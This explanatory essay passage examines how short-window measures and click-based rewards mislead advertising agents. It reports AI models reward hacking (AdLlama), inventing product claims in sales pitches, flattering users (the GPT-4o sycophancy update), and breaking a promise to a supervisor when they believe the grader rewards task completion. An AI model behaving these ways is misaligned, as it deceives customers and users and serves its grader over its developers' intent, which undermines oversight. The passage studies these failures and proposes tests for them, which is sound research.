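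To test rankings, a company could run a reminder and an introduction at the same time, each with its own holdout, and rank them after 7, 28 and 180 days. It should count purchases instead of visits and identify people by their accounts, so that deleted cookies don't shrink the measured late effects. Repeating this for many pairs would show how often the seven-day ranking is wrong, and whether the errors are mostly in slow purchases such as mattresses.

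Better statistics can reduce the amount of data such experiments need. Simionato and colleagues combine people who entered an experiment on different days, giving more weight to the more precise comparisons. In their simulations, the confidence intervals for how users' responses change over time were half as wide as with Google's method. But to estimate the long-run effect, they fit an exponential curve to at most two weeks of data and extend it indefinitely. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to settle into new habits, so a curve fitted to their first two weeks could easily have leveled off too soon.

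The number of people needed in each group depends mostly on how large the late effect is. In the version of the example where some people would have bought anyway, the introduction raises purchases over six months from 3% to 8%. With 10,000 people in each group, the typical error would be about 0.3 percentage points, so the company would almost certainly detect the five-point effect. If the effect were only 0.05 points, the company would need about two million people in each group for the effect to be three times the typical error.

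## What happens when an agent optimises a short-window measure

An early measure that works well for comparing changes made by people may still mislead an agent, because the agent can try far more changes. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible mattress advertisements misleads people and gets more clicks than any honest one. A marketing team that tries 20 advertisements has a 2% chance of including a misleading one, so choosing by clicks will seldom do harm. An agent that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance of finding one and will then prefer it. Clicks could have an excellent record in the team's past tests and still be a bad reward for the agent, whose choice would almost certainly be affected by the surrogate paradox, in which an early measure improves while the late outcome gets worse.

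### A model trained on clicks

In 2024 Meta tested AdLlama, a language model it had trained to write ads that people click on. AdLlama suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser chooses up to five. Meta's delivery system then favors the ones that perform best (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

The researchers started with about seven million pairs of advertisements written by people. The two in each pair differed only in their text, and each had at least 2,000 views on Facebook. They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives every text a score *r* and predicts that text 1 will get a higher click rate than text 2 with probability

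$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A one-point lead, for example, means a probability of 73%. Reinforcement learning then trained AdLlama to write high-scoring text, with penalties for length and for differing too much from the starting model.

Jiang and colleagues regard purchases as the real goal but chose clicks because purchases are rare and therefore much noisier. Even clicks were hard to predict, and the reward model picked the better of two new texts only about 57% of the time.

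The test ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model trained only to imitate good examples. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% of views to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from roughly 1% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests they liked its writing.

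Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. But they report only clicks, views and the numbers of advertisements and versions, not purchases. If the extra visitors bought as often as the others, purchases would also have risen by 6.7%. If purchases rose only about half as fast as visits, as in the Google display experiments, the gain would be about 3.4%. It could also be zero if the new text mostly attracted people who were curious about the advertisement but had no use for the product. The analysis excluded brand advertising and didn't track whether customers returned goods, bought again or started to ignore advertisements.

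The reward model's scores kept rising during training, but after a certain number of steps AdLlama began to write irrelevant or repetitive text. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, since AdLlama was probably exploiting errors in the reward model. To choose a version from before the decline, they used a second reward model trained on different data and asked a small number of people to compare texts. This failure was unrelated to the length of the measurement window, since a reward model that predicted purchases over six months would also have errors to exploit.

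AdLlama had only one round of training, on old advertisements that people had written. A model that kept learning from the results of its own advertisements could correct errors in its click predictions, but it would also have more chances to find text that gets clicks but no sales.

### Sales pitches for simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked directly for dishonesty. They had two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitch, and the other also taught it to predict the customers' comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

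The headline result is 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. These two figures come from different training methods, and the first is really a win rate. Customers preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's 56.3% of the time, when 50% would have been a tie. The results for sales were:

| Model and training | Comparisons won against the original model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
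|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products, so a rise of 14.0% means about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, a difference chance could easily produce. The direction is more convincing than the size, because the rate rose in all four cases. It rose in all four again when the researchers described the simulated customers by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies. The largest of those increases was from 2.4% to 3.6%. But with the customers described by biographies, Qwen became more misleading while winning almost no extra sales.

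Results in a second task, writing social media posts about news stories, depended heavily on the model. The share of Qwen's posts with false information rose from 1.7% to as high as 4.8%, too large a change to be chance. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%.

One of the misleading pitches was for a watch case. The product description didn't say what the case was made of, and the original model didn't mention a material. After training, the model claimed that the case was silicone. A customer who reads only the pitch can't tell that this claim was invented. The simulation ended when the customer chose between pitches, so it didn't include returns from buyers who found that the case wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may punish invented claims.

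People shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is good evidence that simulated customers can predict a first impression. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, so the result isn't evidence about sales over a longer period.

A longer window might have discouraged the silicone claim if the company counted returns a month later. A better measure at the moment of sale, such as an automatic check of each pitch against the product description, might also have discouraged it. RLHS reduced similar false claims by showing the evaluator a simulated outcome. El and Zou didn't try any of these, so their results can't show whether the early cut-off or the unchecked choice caused the claim.

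### Thumbs-up as a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

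OpenAI considers this feedback useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish a test of the feedback alone, and the same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, so how much the feedback contributed is unknown.

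Before the launch, a small group of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, though none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because such tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used to train the model, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on them.

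In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This describes a short window, and someone who enjoys flattery today may plausibly regret acting on it next month. But expert testers had noticed something before the launch, and OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of completing the release. If the company had asked experts to rate the honesty of the same responses and had given those ratings enough weight, it would probably have caught the problem without waiting.

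### Credit for sales that would have happened anyway

Advertising platforms can raise a measured result without misleading any customer. *Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising* (Huang, 2024) gives an example with two equally large groups of people. Everybody in group A will buy with or without the advertisement. Nobody in group B will buy without it, but half will if they see it. The publisher, a website that sells advertising space, can tell the groups apart, but the advertiser can't.

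The advertiser is willing to pay $4 per conversion, so its automated bidding system offers $4 times the conversion rate it has recorded for that publisher. The publisher's choice of audience then determines the next bid:

| Who sees the advertisement | Recorded conversion rate | Next bid per view | Sales caused per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | $4 | 0 |
| Both groups | 75% | $3 | 25 |
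| Group B | 50% | $2 | 50 |

The publisher earns the highest bid by showing the advertisement where it has no effect. An advertiser's own agent would make the same choice if it could tell the groups apart and were rewarded for the number of credited conversions. Lengthening the window wouldn't help, because people in group A buy however long the window is.

To estimate what this costs, Huang placed randomized bids with two major publishers on behalf of one advertiser, fitted a model to the results and simulated several payment rules. The most profitable rule paid a publisher for a conversion only if no other publisher had shown that person the advertisement. It raised the advertiser's return on investment by 20–40% compared with standard attribution. Huang's explanation is that when several publishers choose to show someone the same advertisement, it probably costs each of them little, so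 the advertiser doesn't need to pay them much.

In the same simulations, last-touch and first-touch credit were more profitable than the Shapley value, although the Shapley value is based on each advertisement's added effect. A rule that describes past contributions more accurately can therefore give publishers worse incentives. Huang's preferred rule still pays a publisher for being the only one to reach someone who would have bought anyway. The gains come from a model of how publishers would respond, and no advertiser in the study used the rule.

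Platforms can also misreport when a click happened. Advertisers once had an independent company log each click on its way to the product page. Many now rely on times reported by the platforms themselves, especially for apps and for products on large marketplaces. *Beyond Last-Click* (An, Qi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens if platforms delay these reports. Suppose a customer clicks an advertisement on one platform at 10:40 and on another at 10:50, then buys at 11:00. If the first platform reports its click 15 minutes late, the click appears to have happened at 10:55 and gets all the credit. If it reports 25 minutes late, the report arrives after the purchase and the click gets no credit. The platform doesn't know when the customer will buy, so it has to weigh the risk of losing credit to a later click against the risk of reporting after the purchase. Under a seven-day window, a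 late report could also make an eight-day-old click look recent enough to count.

When two platforms have identical click patterns and both delay their reports to earn more credit, last-click attribution can identify the true last click in as few as 34% of purchases. If their patterns differ, the figure can fall close to zero. An and colleagues propose a rule that bases each platform's credit on the other platforms' reports. A platform's own report must arrive before the purchase, but its timing doesn't otherwise affect the platform's credit, so the platform gains nothing by delaying it.

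If two platforms are identical, for instance, each could get credit whenever the other's click came longer before the purchase than usual. The true last click would then get credit in 75% of purchases. Both platforms would get credit for some purchases and neither for others, but the total would average one credit per purchase. An and colleagues prove that when the platforms' click patterns differ, a version of the rule still credits the true last click at least 70% of the time. The rule protects last-click attribution from false reports, but the last click may still not have caused the sale.

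AI assistants create a similar error even when nobody misreports. A shopper asks an assistant which mattress to buy, then searches for the recommended brand and clicks its search advertisement. Last-click attribution credits the search. *IAB blueprint highlights gaps in measuring AI's sales impact* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites figures from the data company Similarweb on visits to a brand's website within seven days of such a recommendation. Records attribute 55.9% of these visits to search, 19.9% to people going directly to the website and only 8.8% to the assistant. All of the visits fall within a seven-day window, so the window doesn't cause the misattribution.

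An agent trained on such records would move money from whatever earns recommendations into ads for people who search for the brand by name. Ads of this kind brought eBay no measurable short-term benefit. Similarweb also found that people who get a recommendation are 2.5 times as likely to visit the brand's website, but they may have been more interested to begin with, so the figure doesn't show how many visits the assistants caused.

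In November 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, published a framework for sales influenced by AI. *AI-shaped sales often get credited to search and direct, IAB warns* (Rijo, 2026) describes its three categories, Human-Owned, AI-Assisted and AI-Executed, which depend on whether a person or an AI system created the interest, chose the product and completed the purchase. The framework sets out who may claim a role in a sale and what evidence each claim needs, but it doesn't divide the credit into percentages. The IAB concedes that much of the evidence is inside AI platforms that don't yet disclose it. In an IAB survey, 44% of ad buyers used brand searches and direct visits as stand-ins for AI's influence. An agent couldn't use the framework as a reward, but the categories could help a company notice that some of the sales it credits to search came from demand created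 elsewhere.

### Learning what the grader rewards

An agent can exploit a measure without knowing how its developers calculate it. A more capable agent may learn to work out what earns a high score from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its work. This is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

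Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task. The share that broke the promise was:

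| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Both versions came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, so the figures don't describe a model the public has used. The same tendency rose on average across 14 coding evaluations in which the grader's supposed preferences were about style, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

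The experiment involved no delayed outcomes, but it bears on the usual remedy for a short window, which is to lengthen it. Suppose the mattress company's agent has learned to aim at the company's sales count. If the company starts counting sales over six months, minus returns, the agent will aim at the new count. It might design a returns form that few customers can complete. The longer window would stop the agent from getting credit for mattresses returned in the third week, but only as long as the company still heard about those returns.

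### Telling a short window from a poor measure

A company could test whether harm comes from the window or the measure by training four agents, one for each combination of a short or long window and two measures. The measures would be the sales that attribution credits to an advertisement and the sales that the advertisement caused, according to a holdout. Harm comes from the window if it disappears with a longer window and the same measure, and from the measure if it disappears when the company counts caused sales over the same period.

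These are the choices the four agents would make in Huang's example and in the two versions of the reminder and introduction example:

| | Credited sales, 7 days | Credited sales, 6 months | Caused sales, 7 days | Caused sales, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements caused every purchase | Reminder | Introduction | Reminder | Introduction |
| Some people would have bought anyway | Reminder | Introduction | Introduction | Introduction |
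| Huang's two groups | Group A | Group A | Group B | Group B |

When the advertisements caused every purchase, only a longer window corrects the agent's choice. In Huang's example, only the better measure, the holdout, does. When some of the mattress buyers would have bought anyway, either change is enough, because the agent chooses wrongly only if it has both a short window and a measure that ignores causes. A company that tried only one change would blame only the fault that change fixed. It would have to compare all four agents to see that the error required both faults.

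To give the agents equal data, the company could show a wide range of advertisements at random for six months, with a holdout, and record everything that followed. It would then train all four agents on this record, but hide what happened after day seven from two of them. Each agent would then advertise to a new random group. The company would judge all four by the sales they caused over the next six months, minus returns, using results that none had trained on.

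The company should also save and test versions of each agent from several stages of training. AdLlama's scores kept rising after its writing had deteriorated, and testing only the last version wouldn't show when that began. If the early versions raise both the score and real sales, and the later ones raise only the score, the measure is useful for limited training but fails with more training. Including advertisements written by people would test the dispute about proxies by showing whether the seven-day score predicts six-month sales better for those advertisements than for the agent's. Facebook's and YouTube's experiments with clickbait suggest that it might, since low-quality content did well there only at first.

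Højmark and colleagues' method could then show whether the agent responds to customers or to how the grader counts sales. The company would use invented documents to tell two copies of the agent trained on seven-day sales that the company wants lasting sales. It would also tell one copy that the grader counts only the first week of sales, and the other that the grader counts six months. If the two copies then wrote different advertisements for the same mattress, the agent would be following the grader rather than the company's wishes, and a longer window alone wouldn't fix that.
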